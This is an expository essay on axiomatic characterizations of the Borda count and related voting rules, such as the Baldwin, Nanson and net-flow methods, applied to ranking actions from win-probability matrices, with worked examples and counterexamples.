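Young considered rules that take complete rankings from any finite number of voters and return a winner, or several if there is a tie. The ballot abc ranks a first, b second and c third.

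*Neutrality* means that the candidates' names make no difference. If the ballots abc and acb elect a, then bac and bca must elect b, because they are the same ballots with the names a and b exchanged. A rule that breaks ties in favour of the incumbent violates neutrality.

*Consistency* requires that if two separate groups of voters have any winners in common, exactly those common winners win when the groups vote together. For example, under the Borda count, the ballots abc and bac produce a tie between a and b, with 3 points each, and the ballot acb elects a. All three ballots together should therefore elect a alone, and they do, with 5 points for a, 3 for b and 1 for c. Every positional rule is consistent, because a candidate's combined total is the sum of its totals in the two groups.

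*Faithfulness* means that when there is only one voter, that voter's first choice is the only winner. Antiplurality, which gives 1 point for every place except the last, violates this axiom because a and b tie when the only ballot is abc.

*Cancellation* requires all candidates to tie overall whenever every pairwise contest is a tie. For example, the ballots abc and cba rank every pair in opposite orders, so a, b and c must tie. Under the Borda count, each gets 2 points.

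Young proved that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Consistency and cancellation together imply that every voter counts equally, so this is not a separate axiom.

### From the axioms to equal steps

Young's proof uses linear algebra and graph theory to cover any number of candidates. For three candidates, a similar argument needs only arithmetic.

The margin of a over b is the number of voters who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. The first step is to show that the winners depend only on the margins. Suppose P and Q are two sets of ballots with the same margins, and let −P be P with every ballot reversed. In P and −P together, every pair is tied, so every candidate wins by cancellation. If we add Q, consistency says the winners are those the two groups have in common, which are the winners of Q. Every pair is also tied in Q and −P together, so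 adding P gives the winners of P. Both merged electorates consist of P, −P and Q, so P and Q must have the same winners. Exchanging two voters' ballots doesn't change the margins, so all voters count equally.

Next, take the ballots abc, bca and cab. Here a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by 2 to 1. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a gives the same three ballots, so by neutrality all three candidates tie. Adding this group to any electorate therefore leaves the winners unchanged, although it raises the margins of a over b, b over c and c over a by 1 each. Call these margins x, y and z. Two electorates with the same values of x − z, y − x and z − y differ only by some number of copies of this group, so they have the same winners.

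These differences are the candidates' net wins. For example, a's margin over b is x and its margin over c is −z, so x − z is the number of pairwise votes a wins minus the number it loses. A ballot ranking a first, b second and c third adds 2 to a's net wins, 0 to b's and −2 to c's. These values are equally spaced, so net wins are Borda points on a different scale.

It remains to show that the candidate with the most net wins is elected. The ballots abc and acb give net wins of 4, −2 and −2, and they elect a by faithfulness and consistency. The ballots abc and bac give net wins of 2, 2 and −4, and they must elect a and b, and not c. By neutrality, a and b both win or both lose, so otherwise c would be among the winners. Adding cab and cba, which elect c, would then make c the sole winner of the four ballots. This contradicts cancellation, because every pair of candidates is tied across the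 four ballots.

In any electorate, we can label the candidates a, b and c so that their net wins are p ≥ q ≥ r. Six copies of the electorate have the same net wins as p − q copies of the first pair of ballots plus q − r copies of the second. Since a wins in both pairs, a wins the election, alone if p > q and jointly with b if p = q > r. If all three numbers are zero, everyone ties. In each case, the winners are the same as under Borda.

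Faithfulness contributes very little to the proof. Bubboloni and Gori (2024), in *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule*, prove that the other three axioms leave just three rules: the Borda count, the Borda count with the lowest total winning, and the rule under which every alternative always wins. On a single ballot ranking a first, b second and c third, the Borda count elects a, the reversed count elects c, and the third rule elects all three. Faithfulness requires a to be the only winner, so it leaves only the Borda count.

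The theorem also rules out the average of squared win probabilities, which passed all the tests in the previous section. Replacing each win probability with a share of the voters turns that score into a voting rule that satisfies neutrality, faithfulness and cancellation. With seven ballots abc and three ballots bca, this rule elects b with a score of 0.545 to 0.49 for a, while the Borda count elects a by 14 points to 13. The two rules therefore differ, so this one must violate consistency.

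### The axiom that other positional rules violate

Every positional rule satisfies neutrality and consistency, and any that gives more points for first place than for second also satisfies faithfulness. Cancellation therefore has to exclude all of these except Borda. Two pairs of ballots show how it excludes plurality:

| Ballots | Pairwise contests | Plurality winners | Borda winners |
|---|---|---|---|
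| abc, cba | all 1–1 | a and c | a, b and c |
| bac, cab | all 1–1 | b and c | a, b and c |

The pairwise results are identical, but the plurality winners differ. Plurality therefore violates cancellation, and pairwise results alone do not determine the plurality winner.

The same ballots rule out every other positional rule for three candidates. Suppose first place earns 1 point, second place s and third place 0. In the first pair of ballots, a and c get 1 point each and b gets 2s, so all three tie only if s is 1/2. If s is larger, b wins the first pair and a wins the second.

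With four candidates, a ballot and its reverse are no longer enough to single out Borda. They require the step from first to second place to equal the step from third to fourth, but a scale of 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0 also meets that requirement. The ballots abcd, cbad, dbac and dcab rule this scale out. Every pairwise contest is tied 2–2, but a comes first once and third three times, while b comes second three times and last once, so a gets 1.3 points and b gets 2.7. Candidate c takes each place once. Setting a's score equal to c's means that two third places must be worth a second plus a fourth, and setting b's score equal to c's means that two second places must be worth a first plus a third. Both conditions hold only if all the steps are equal.

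A learner that sees only the results of duels has little choice but to accept cancellation. It can't tell from the data how often an action would have come first among all the actions, so Borda is the only positional rule it can compute. In an election, the full ballots are available, and a supporter of plurality can reasonably reject the axiom. In the ballots abc and cba, the two voters have opposite favourites and b is the compromise. In bac and cab, the compromise is a. Someone who thinks that first choices or compromises deserve special weight has a reason to treat the two pairs differently.

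Whether plurality satisfies the axioms also depends on the kind of ballot. If voters name only a favourite, Bubboloni and Gori show that the same axioms characterize plurality. If voters divide the candidates into acceptable and unacceptable ones, the axioms characterize approval voting, in which the candidate acceptable to the most voters wins. Young's theorem therefore counts against using plurality on complete rankings, where it ignores everything below first place, but not against plurality in general.

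Plurality also has a characterization for complete rankings. Chebotarev and Shamis list Richelson's result that plurality is characterized by neutrality, consistency, equal treatment of voters and the requirement that removing a candidate never changes who wins if every voter ranks that candidate below some other particular candidate. Plurality satisfies the last axiom because such a candidate has no first places to redistribute. Borda violates it because the candidate's presence can affect how many points the others get, which is one case of a wider problem with irrelevant options. Since both rules have characterizations, having one is not enough reason for an organisation to choose Borda. The choice depends on whether, for the purpose of the vote, cancellation is worth more than being unaffected by the removal of such candidates.

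Other theorems derive Borda from different assumptions, which helps a little because someone who doubts cancellation may find those more convincing. Farkas and Nitzan's theorem starts from unanimity. For each candidate, their rule counts the swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to put that candidate first on every ballot, and it elects the candidate with the lowest count. A candidate in place k on a ballot needs k − 1 swaps, so the candidate with the lowest total has the most Borda points.

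*How should we score athletes and candidates* (2019) uses reversal symmetry, the requirement that reversing every ballot reverses the result. This axiom is weak by itself, but Borda is the only positional rule that satisfies it and also keeps the order of the other candidates when a candidate that everyone ranks first drops out. The theorem also holds if the candidate who drops out is one that everyone ranks last. The paper explains the result with geometric scoring rules, in which each step up the scale is p times the step below it. Reversing the ballots turns a rule with parameter p into one with parameter 1/p, and the two are the same only when p is 1, which gives Borda. Reversal symmetry seems natural if the aim is to measure overall standing. It is harder to defend for a motor-racing championship whose organisers want to reward wins more than they punish last places.

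### Full rankings and repeated tournaments

Young's theorem is about winners, but a learner may need a ranking of every action. Nitzan and Rubinstein (1981), in *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, proved a version for full rankings. They kept neutrality and cancellation and restated consistency for pairs. If two groups both rank a at least as high as b, the merged electorate does too, and it ranks a strictly higher if either group does.

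This theorem uses monotonicity in place of faithfulness. Suppose a ranks at least as high as b, and one voter who preferred a third candidate c to a switches to preferring a to c. After the switch, a must rank strictly above b. This axiom rules out both the reversed Borda count, where the switch would hurt a, and the rule that always ties all candidates, where it would have no effect.

Nitzan and Rubinstein also allowed inconsistent voters, who pick a favourite from every pair but may prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. They point out that this fits a tournament with several rounds, in which every player plays every other once per round and no match is drawn. If each round is treated as a voter, the theorem implies that ranking players by total wins is the only method that satisfies the four axioms. This brings the result closer to duels between actions, whose outcomes may also form cycles.

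For each axiom, there is a rule that violates only that one. Multiplying each candidate's net wins by a fixed number specific to that candidate violates only neutrality, and reversing the Borda ranking violates only monotonicity. Ranking candidates by how many opponents they beat or tie by majority, with Borda points to break ties, violates only consistency. Squaring the number of candidates each voter places below a given candidate, then adding up the squares, violates only cancellation.

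The assumption that every pair meets once per round matters, because learners usually compare some pairs more often than others. Suppose a and b split their duels evenly, and a learner collects two batches of duels against c under different conditions:

| | a against c | b against c |
|---|---|---|
| First batch | 9 of 10 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Second batch | 30 of 100 (30%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
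| Both together | 39 of 110 (35%) | 82 of 110 (75%) |

Action a has the higher estimated Borda score in each batch, but b has the higher score in the pooled data. The pooled estimate violates consistency, even though it is a Borda score, because most of a's duels happened under the conditions where c was hard to beat. Equal numbers of duels for every pair in each batch would prevent the reversal. A designer who cites Young's theorem to justify a Borda score should check that the data are balanced in this way, or correct for the imbalance.

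### Candidates that lose every pairwise contest

The Borda count never elects a Condorcet loser, a candidate that loses to every other candidate by a majority. Such a candidate gets less than half the votes in every pairwise contest, so its Borda score is below 1/2. The average score is exactly 1/2, so some other candidate must score higher. The same reasoning applies to an action whose win probability is below 1/2 against every rival.

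Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, credit Fishburn and Gehrlein (1976) and Okamoto and Sakai (2019) with proving that every positional rule except Borda elects a Condorcet loser for some set of ballots. Nurmi, in *Assessing Borda's Rule and Its Modifications*, considers it one of the main justifications for the Borda count that it never elects a Condorcet loser, and finds that two modified versions can elect one.

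Borda's own example of 21 electors gives weaker support to his rule than this theorem does. The plurality winner in it is a majority loser, a candidate that more than half the voters put last, and many positional rules avoid electing majority losers. According to *How should we score athletes and candidates*, geometric scoring rules never rank a majority loser first when 0 < p ≤ 1. To exclude every rule but his own, Borda would have needed examples in which the Condorcet loser is not last on most ballots.

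How often the other rules fail depends on how far they are from Borda. Doi and Nakamura reproduce calculations by Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes for three candidates and 101 voters, which give the probability that a rule elects the Condorcet loser when there is one. First place is worth 1 point and last place 0:

| Points for second place | 0 (plurality) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 (Borda) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 (antiplurality) |
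|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 4.7% | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 4.5% |

Doi and Nakamura prove that no positional rule except Borda "CL-dominates" any other. One rule CL-dominates a second if the second elects a Condorcet loser whenever the first does, and also for some set of ballots where the first does not. Borda dominates every other positional rule because it never elects a Condorcet loser. By this strict criterion, moving closer to Borda does not always help, although the figures suggest that it does. Even a rule that gives 0.499 points for second place fails to dominate plurality.

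An election with 37 voters shows why. Fifteen voters rank the candidates acb, three bac, thirteen bca, three cab and three cba. Candidate a loses to both b and c by 19 votes to 18, so it is the Condorcet loser. Plurality elects b, with 16 first places to 15 for a and 6 for c. With 0.4 points for second place, a wins with 17.4 points to 17.2 for each of the others. In Borda's example, plurality elects the Condorcet loser and the rule with 0.4 points doesn't, so neither rule is better for every set of ballots.

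This result is a limited objection to near-Borda rules, because a single unfavourable set of ballots, however rare, is enough to prevent dominance. In the calculations above, plurality elected the Condorcet loser 47 times as often as the rule with 0.4 points. The probabilities are more informative than the dominance theorem for someone who cares how often a rule goes wrong.

The theorem also covers only positional rules, and Borda is not the only way of scoring a win-probability matrix that avoids putting a Condorcet loser first. Scoring each action by the average of its squared win probabilities does too. For any pair, the squares p² and (1−p)² sum to at least 1/2, so the average score across all actions is at least 1/4. A Condorcet loser's win probabilities are all below 1/2, so its score is below 1/4 and some other action scores higher.

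### Applying Borda in rounds

Changing the consistency axiom leads to a different family of rules. In *recursive* Borda rules, the counter computes Borda scores, eliminates one or more of the lowest scorers, recomputes the scores among the survivors, and repeats until the remaining candidates are tied. Candidates that survive longer rank higher. The Baldwin rule eliminates only the candidates with the lowest score, and the Nanson rule eliminates every candidate at or below the average score. *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) also studies a strict Nanson rule, which eliminates only candidates below the average. The University of Melbourne and the city of Marquette, Michigan, have used recursive Borda rules in elections. Marquette repealed its ordinance in 1933 because the counting was too complicated.

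Repeating the Borda count uses information that a single count leaves out. In one example from Goto and Nakada, the ballots abc, abc and bca give a and b 4 points each and c 1 point, as do the ballots acb, bac and bac. A single Borda count ties a and b in both cases. A recursive rule eliminates c and then compares a with b directly, which puts a first in the first case and b first in the second.

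A Condorcet winner, if there is one, always wins under these three rules. It gets more than half the votes in every head-to-head contest, so its score is above average in every round. The Borda count does not always elect the Condorcet winner. Goto and Nakada prove that a recursive Borda rule always does so if and only if it never eliminates a candidate with an above-average score. Under this condition, the Baldwin rule eliminates as few candidates as possible in each round, and the Nanson rule as many as possible.

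The price is consistency in Young's sense, which no recursive Borda rule satisfies. Goto and Nakada prove this with two groups of voters:

| Group | Ballots | Borda points (a, b, c) | Recursive ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 12 voters | 4 bac, 4 cba, 4 acb | 12, 12, 12 | all tied |
| Second, 6 voters | 3 abc, 1 cab, 2 bca | 7, 7, 4 | a, b, c |
| Both, 18 voters | all of the above | 19, 19, 16 | b, a, c |

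Adding the first group, which ties all three candidates, reverses the second group's ranking of a and b, which violates consistency. The first group's preferences form a cycle in which b beats a, a beats c and c beats b, each by 8 votes to 4. Young's axioms make such a cycle cancel out, as in the proof for three candidates, but in a recursive count it cancels only while all three candidates are present. Once c is removed, the first group's 8 votes to 4 for b over a outweigh the second group's 4 to 2 for a over b.

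The two kinds of rule differ mainly over whether those votes should count. If c was never a serious option, the majority for b over a looks like relevant evidence. But if all three options remain open, the same voters also produced equally large majorities for a over c and c over b, and it is hard to see why only one of the three should affect the result. The axioms make this disagreement precise but do not resolve it.

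Goto and Nakada replace consistency with a weaker axiom that applies only to the candidates a rule eliminates in the current round. Among other things, if two groups of voters would both eliminate a candidate, the merged electorate must eliminate it too. Another axiom requires the rule to rank the survivors as it would if they had been the only candidates from the start. Goto and Nakada also weaken faithfulness, so that with a single voter, that voter's first choice only has to survive the first round. With neutrality and cancellation, these axioms characterize a class of recursive Borda rules that includes all three named above. The guarantee for Condorcet winners follows from these axioms, although none of them is stated in terms of Condorcet winners or Borda scores.

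One further change singles out the Baldwin rule by requiring that, if two groups would eliminate some of the same candidates, the merged electorate eliminates exactly those candidates. Singling out the Nanson rule instead requires that a candidate who ties with every opponent is always eliminated in the first round. *Note on an Axiomatization of the Baldwin Rule* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) gives a simpler proof for the Baldwin rule that avoids linear algebra. It uses a stronger cancellation axiom, under which all candidates tie whenever their Borda scores are equal, even if some pairwise contests are not tied. Because this axiom already refers to Borda scores, the proof explains less about why they appear in the rule.

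## Theorems about win-probability matrices, and how the two lists of axioms compare

Young's axioms describe what should happen when groups of voters merge, but a program that searches a game tree has no voters. At each position it has a single win-probability matrix, from which it must rank or score the actions. Axioms for this setting specify which changes to the matrix's entries should affect the result.

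Young's cancellation and consistency axioms together imply that the winners of an election depend only on the pairwise margins. A method that uses only the win-probability matrix assumes this from the start. For such a method, cancellation requires only that the actions tie when every win probability is 1/2, and neutrality already guarantees this because renaming the actions leaves that matrix unchanged. Consistency still constrains the method, because merging two electorates means taking a weighted average of their matrices.

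### Bouyssou's theorem

Bouyssou (1992), in *Ranking methods based on valued preference relations*, characterized the net flow method, which ranks actions by how much they win minus how much they lose:

$$N(a) = \sum_{b \neq a}\big(P(a \succ b) - P(b \succ a)\big).$$

If P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ a) add up to 1, each term equals 2P(a ≻ b) − 1, so N(a) = (n−1)(2B(a) − 1). Net flow then ranks actions in the same order as the Borda score. The four treatments A, B, C and D from the earlier example have net flows of 1.8, −1.8, −1 and 1.

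The two methods can disagree if the two win probabilities for a pair don't add up to 1. Suppose a wins half its games against c and draws the rest, while b wins 60% of its games against c and loses the rest. If draws count as zero, b has the higher win rate, 0.6 against 0.5, but a has the higher net flow, 0.5 against 0.2. Counting a draw as half a win raises a's win rate to 0.75, so both methods rank a above b.

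Bouyssou's theorem uses three axioms. *Neutrality* again means that the actions' names make no difference. *Strong monotonicity* requires that if *a* ranks at least as high as *b*, and *a*'s win probability against any opponent then rises, *a* ends up strictly above *b*. Bouyssou calls this a very strong property because it rules out thresholds. Ranking by the share of opponents beaten violates it, since raising a win probability from 0.6 to 0.7 doesn't change that share.

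The remaining axiom, *independence of circuits*, takes the place of consistency. A circuit is a closed chain of actions, such as a to b to c and back to a. Suppose P(a ≻ b), P(b ≻ c) and P(c ≻ a) all rise by the same amount, and the three opposite probabilities fall by that amount. Each action then gains against one opponent what it loses against another. The axiom requires the ranking to stay the same.

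The earlier example of a drug, a mild remedy and no treatment shows the effect. The drug beats the remedy with probability 0.7, the remedy beats no treatment with probability 1, and no treatment beats the drug with probability 0.3. Lowering all three numbers by 0.2 gives 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1:

| Treatment | Win probabilities before | Win probabilities after | Borda score before and after | Average of squares before | Average of squares after |
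|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.7 (remedy), 0.7 (none) | 0.5 (remedy), 0.9 (none) | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Remedy | 0.3 (drug), 1 (none) | 0.5 (drug), 0.8 (none) | 0.65 | 0.545 | 0.445 |
| None | 0.3 (drug), 0 (remedy) | 0.1 (drug), 0.2 (remedy) | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.025 |

The Borda scores stay the same, but the average of squared win probabilities now ranks the drug first instead of the remedy. Ranking by this average satisfies neutrality and strong monotonicity, so circuit independence is the axiom that excludes it.

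Bouyssou proved that net flow is the only ranking method that satisfies all three axioms. The theorem covers tables in which the two entries for a pair can add up to anything between 0 and 2. In these tables, circuit independence also applies to circuits of two actions, so only the difference between the two entries matters. Uniqueness doesn't automatically carry over to win-probability matrices, because a method has to satisfy the axioms in fewer cases, but the proof still works if every change to P(a ≻ b) comes with the opposite change to P(b ≻ a).

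Its first step is to show that actions with equal Borda scores tie. Suppose a and b have equal scores, and make a second matrix by exchanging their names. Every action has the same score in both matrices, so whatever an action gains against some opponents from the first matrix to the second, it loses against others. Following these gains from action to action eventually leads back to an action already visited, which completes a circuit. Shifting probability around that circuit makes at least one more pair match the second matrix, and repeating this makes them all match. Longer circuits can be split into circuits of three. For example, a shift around a, b, c, d is the same as a shift around a, b, c followed by one around a, c, d, because the changes between a and c cancel out. Circuit independence therefore gives both matrices the same ranking. By neutrality, exchanging the names also exchanges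 the two actions' places, so a and b must tie.

Now suppose a has the higher score. We can lower a's win probabilities and raise b's until the scores are equal, and the two actions then tie. Undoing these changes can only help a or hurt b, so strong monotonicity ranks a strictly above b.

The proof may use matrices that independent outcomes cannot produce, so the theorem applies to methods designed to rank any matrix, including those that come from duels. A method that handles only stored outcomes could satisfy the axioms on a smaller set of matrices, and the proof does not show whether it must agree with Borda.

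The counterexamples that show no axiom is redundant also depend on the set of matrices. To show that circuit independence is needed, Bouyssou used a method that adds up an action's squared chances of winning and subtracts its squared chances of losing. This method is not a counterexample for win probabilities, because p² − (1−p)² = 2p − 1, which makes it the same as net flow. The average of squares in the table can replace it.

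Bouyssou's *A note on the sum of differences choice function* gives a companion result about choosing the best actions instead of ranking them all. The same three axioms lead to choosing the actions with the highest net flow. If strong monotonicity is relaxed, so that a chosen action only has to stay chosen when it improves, other methods are possible, such as choosing every action whose net flow is within some fixed distance of the highest. A program could therefore keep near-ties open and still satisfy the relaxed axioms.

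### Why circuits might or might not matter

Any win-probability matrix can be split into a part that depends only on Borda scores and a part made up of circuits:

$$P(a \succ b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{n-1}{n}\big(B(a) - B(b)\big) + C(a,b),$$

where each action's values of C add up to 0 over its opponents. In the original drug example, the score part gives the drug a 0.533 chance against the remedy, the remedy 0.833 against no treatment, and no treatment 0.133 against the drug. The true figures are all higher by 1/6, so the rest of the matrix is a single circuit of that size. Circuit independence tells a ranking method to ignore it.

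*Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (2016) traces this kind of split to Young's 1974 proof and later work by Zwicker and Saari. If there is no circuit part, the action with the higher Borda score wins each pairwise contest. A large enough circuit part can reverse some of these results and still leave the pairwise winners in a consistent order, but one that differs from Borda's.

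In elections, circuit independence doesn't need a separate axiom. The proof of Young's theorem for three candidates already relied on this, and Goto and Nakada derive a version for any number of candidates, using only their weakened form of consistency. In an election with nothing but a cycle among three candidates, neutrality treats those three alike and all the others alike. Exchanging two of the three reverses the cycle, so the cycle and its reverse must eliminate the same candidates. If they eliminated any candidates, merging the two electorates would eliminate the same ones. But every pairwise contest in the merged electorate is a tie, so cancellation requires all candidates to tie. Therefore, all candidates must also tie in the original election.

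Another matrix theorem replaces circuit independence with additivity, which is closer to consistency. Chebotarev and Shamis list this result, by Barzilai and Golany, for tables of margins, in which the entry for b against a is minus the entry for a against b. It assumes neutrality, additivity and recovery. Additivity means that adding two tables adds their scores. Recovery means that if every entry is the difference between two actions' ratings, the method must return those ratings. The only method that satisfies all three axioms gives each action its average margin, which is the Borda score on a different scale. This follows from the same split as before. Recovery fixes the scores for the part without circuits. Neutrality and additivity make every circuit contribute nothing, because a circuit and its reverse must have equal scores that add up to zero.

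These results don't settle whether circuits should count. In the drug example, lowering the three probabilities by 0.3 instead of 0.2 gives the drug a 40% chance of beating the remedy and makes it certain to beat no treatment. The remedy now wins 60% of the time against the drug and 70% against no treatment, so it wins more often than not against both. But the Borda scores are still 0.7 for the drug and 0.65 for the remedy. Someone who thinks an action should rank first if it wins more often than not against every other action has a clear reason to reject circuit independence.

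The Borda–Condorcet rule is an alternative that gives more credit for beating strong opponents. Villar developed it with Herrero and describes it in *An elementary algorithm to make quantitative assessments from multidimensional, unstructured, categorical data* (2022). An action's score is the share of time it would spend as champion in an endless series of contests, where the current champion faces a random challenger and the winner stays on. In the original example, the drug is champion 54% of the time and the remedy 37%. After the shift of 0.3, the remedy leads with 47% to the drug's 45%. Good actions are champion more often, so a challenger's chances against them matter more, whereas the Borda score gives the same credit for a win against no treatment as for one against the drug.

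Bouyssou also warns that net flow relies on the size of the numbers, so it isn't suitable when they express only an order of credibility. This is less of a problem for win probabilities, where a rise of 0.1 always means one more win in every ten contests. But using net flow also requires assuming that one more win in ten against the remedy makes up for one fewer against no treatment.

### Villar's theorem for the numerical score

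Bouyssou's theorem determines the ranking but not the scores. For example, doubling each Borda score and adding 3 would not change the order. In the same 2022 paper, Villar characterizes the score itself for problems where people compare options on several criteria. With one criterion, the five axioms are as follows.

*Independence* means that an action's score depends only on its own row of the matrix. This excludes the Borda–Condorcet rule, where an opponent's results against others also count. *Symmetry* means that two actions with the same win probabilities get the same score.

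*Uniformity* means that equal increases in a win probability have equal effects, whatever the starting level. Raising P(a ≻ b) from 0.3 to 0.4 must add as much to a's score as raising it from 0.4 to 0.5. A score based on squared win probabilities violates this, because the square rises by 0.07 in the first case and 0.09 in the second.

Villar's *neutrality* differs from Young's. It requires that a given increase in an action's win probability add the same amount to its score, whichever opponent the increase is against. The average of the squared win probabilities satisfies Young's version but violates Villar's, because an extra 0.1 adds more where the win probability is already high.

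Finally, *scale* fixes the endpoints. An action that always beats every other scores 1, and one that always loses to every other scores 0.

With one criterion, B(a) is the only score that satisfies these axioms. By independence, the score is some function of a's win probabilities. By neutrality, we can take 0.1 from a's win probability against one opponent and add it to a's win probability against another without changing the score, so the score depends only on the total. Uniformity then makes the score increase linearly with the total. Scale sets the score to 0 when the total is 0 and to 1 when the total is n − 1, so the score is the total divided by n − 1, which is B(a).

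Villar's proof uses uniformity to write the score as a sum. Uniformity alone doesn't guarantee a sum, because the product of an action's win probabilities also satisfies it. The product is linear in each probability when the others are fixed. It also satisfies independence, symmetry and scale, but it violates Villar's neutrality. For an action with win probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, raising the 0.5 by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the product, while raising the 0.9 by 0.1 adds 0.05.

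Dropping uniformity, by contrast, has no effect on the ranking if more wins always mean a higher score. For example, the square root of B(a) satisfies the other four axioms and ranks actions in the same order. Villar's neutrality is therefore the most important axiom for a program that only needs to pick the best action. Uniformity matters when the program also uses the size of the score, as in tree search.

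Symmetry plays no part in this argument, because scale already gives every action the same endpoints. Villar needs it when there are several criteria and the score is a weighted average of the Borda scores on each. Without symmetry, the weights could differ between actions. The axioms don't determine the weights. Villar weighted health, education and income equally when comparing 66 countries with very high human development. The United States ranked 6th, up from 21st on the United Nations' Human Development Index, while Hong Kong fell from 4th to 16th. Much of the difference between the two rankings arises because Borda scores ignore the size of the gaps between countries.

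The published version, *The precedence function* (Villar, 2023), states the axioms in terms of the number of people who prefer each option. Its scale axiom also requires that an option everyone considers equal to all the others score 1/2. The half point for a tie therefore follows from the axioms, whereas the earlier paper included it in the definition of the matrix.

### A shorter list that is not enough

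*Old rockers* (Villar, 2023) proposes a shorter list of four axioms, which would be easier to defend. Separability means that a candidate's score depends only on its own comparisons with the others, and anonymity means that all voters count equally. Monotonicity means that a candidate's score rises when a voter prefers it in one more comparison, and symmetry means that candidates the voters can't distinguish must tie. According to the paper, only the Borda ranking satisfies all four.

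This is wrong. One counterexample is the rule that counts how many voters prefer a candidate to each opponent, squares the counts and adds them up. The sum depends only on the candidate's own comparisons, treats voters alike, rises with each additional vote and gives equal scores to candidates with equal support. But in the earlier election with seven ballots abc and three ballots bca, the sum of squares elects b, while Borda elects a.

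The error in the proof is the claim that symmetry makes the score depend only on a candidate's total votes. Symmetry applies to candidates that voters can't tell apart, but a and b have similar totals from very different records. Candidate a gets 7 votes against each opponent, while b gets 3 against a and 10 against c. The neutrality axiom from Villar's other papers justifies the step, because it makes a vote against c worth as much as a vote against any other opponent. The short list doesn't include this axiom, so it can't justify preferring the Borda score to the average of squares.

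### The three properties beside the voting axioms

The properties that Joppen and Fürnkranz gave for the Borda score cover only part of what these theorems require:

| Requirement | Joppen and Fürnkranz | Young | Bouyssou | Villar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of actions | Symmetry, for actions with equal outcomes | Neutrality | Neutrality | Symmetry |
| Clear winners and losers | Conditions for scores of 1 and 0 | Faithfulness, for a single voter | Follows from the axioms | Scale |
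| Response to an improvement | None | Follows from the axioms | Strong monotonicity | Follows from the axioms |
| How comparisons combine | None | Consistency and cancellation | Circuit independence | Independence, uniformity and neutrality |
| Range from 0 to 1 | Yes | None | None | Follows from the axioms |

Symmetry is weaker than neutrality. As Bouyssou notes, neutrality implies that two actions tie if they are even with each other and have the same results against every other action. Two actions with the same distribution of independent outcomes meet that condition, so they tie under neutrality. Neutrality also applies to actions with different distributions, while symmetry does not. A program that added a small bonus to the score of one particular action whenever no other action had the same distribution would still satisfy symmetry, but not neutrality.

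Joppen and Fürnkranz's conditions for scores of 1 and 0 are slightly stronger than Villar's scale axiom, because they also require that no other action gets those scores. The product of win probabilities satisfies the scale axiom but not the stronger condition for 0, because a single certain loss makes the product 0. For rankings, the condition for a score of 1 resembles what Chebotarev and Shamis call weak unanimity, under which a candidate that every voter prefers in every comparison must be the only winner. Few plausible voting rules violate weak unanimity, so it doesn't narrow the choice much.

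Keeping scores between 0 and 1 is convenient but doesn't affect the order of the actions. Any score with a known minimum and maximum can be rescaled to that range.

The important gap is in the fourth row. Each theorem has at least one axiom about how results against different opponents, or from different groups of voters, combine into an overall result. None of the three properties covers this. They deal with actions that always win, actions that always lose and actions with equal outcomes, and most choices a program faces involve none of these.

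Any positional rule also has all three properties if it gives 1 point for first place, 0 for last and something strictly in between for every other place, with tied actions sharing the points for the places they occupy. All the available actions produce an outcome at the same time, and an action's score is the average number of points it earns. The score is 1 only if the action always comes first alone, and 0 only if it always comes last alone. Actions with the same distribution of independent outcomes have the same chance of each place, so they get the same score. Plurality doesn't have all three properties, because it gives 0 to an action that always comes second.

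The drug example shows how much this leaves open. The drug cures 70% of patients, which puts it first, ahead of the remedy and no treatment. For the other 30% it is fatal, so the remedy comes first, no treatment second and the drug last. If second place earns s points, the scores are

$$\text{drug: } 0.7, \qquad \text{remedy: } 0.3 + 0.7s, \qquad \text{no treatment: } 0.3s.$$

Borda uses s = 0.5, which puts the drug first. With s = 0.6 the scores are 0.7, 0.72 and 0.18, and the remedy ranks first. The order changes at s = 4/7, or about 0.57. Both rules have every property on Joppen and Fürnkranz's list, so a doctor can't use the list to choose between them.

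A learner that has only duel results must use s = 0.5, because Borda is the only positional rule whose results can be computed from pairwise votes, as *Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* (2022) also observes. But Joppen and Fürnkranz's program stores the outcomes of each action, so it could compute each action's chance of finishing in each place and use any value of s. For such a program, using only win probabilities is a design choice. The three properties don't justify that choice, but a judgement that a win should count the same against any opponent could.

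## Counterexamples: majority winners, added actions and duplicates

An action's Borda score depends on which other actions are available, because a win counts the same against any opponent. Suppose action a gives an outcome of 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while b always gives 2. With only these two actions, a scores 0.6 and b scores 0.4. If we add c, which always gives 1, a beats c whenever a gives 3, so a's score stays at 0.6. But b always beats c, so b's score rises to (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7. If we then add d, which always gives 2.5, b always loses to d, and b's score falls to (0.4 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.467.

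| Available actions | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Score of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | – |
| a, b, c | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | – |
| a, b, c, d | 0.6 | 0.467 | 0.133 | 0.8 |

Adding d puts a back ahead of b, although d now ranks first. In all three sets, a beats every other action with probability 0.6, so it is the Condorcet winner. The reversals follow from the expected-percentile result. If an outcome of 0 has value 0 and an outcome of 3 has value 1, adding c raises the implied value of b's outcome from 0.47 to 0.68, and adding d lowers it to 0.49.

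### When the Condorcet winner loses

This can happen even if a has a larger advantage. Suppose a beats b with probability p, and also beats each of k poor actions like c with probability p, while b always beats the poor actions. Then b has the higher score whenever p is below (k+1)/(k+2). One poor action is enough if p is below 2/3, and nine are enough if p is 0.9. Unless p is 1, adding enough poor actions will always give b the higher score. However, a Condorcet winner's score is always above average.

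Whether a should rank first depends on what the ranking is for. It does better than each other action 60% of the time, but it gives the worst outcome 40% of the time, and b never does. We can't tell from the order of outcomes alone whether that risk is worth taking.

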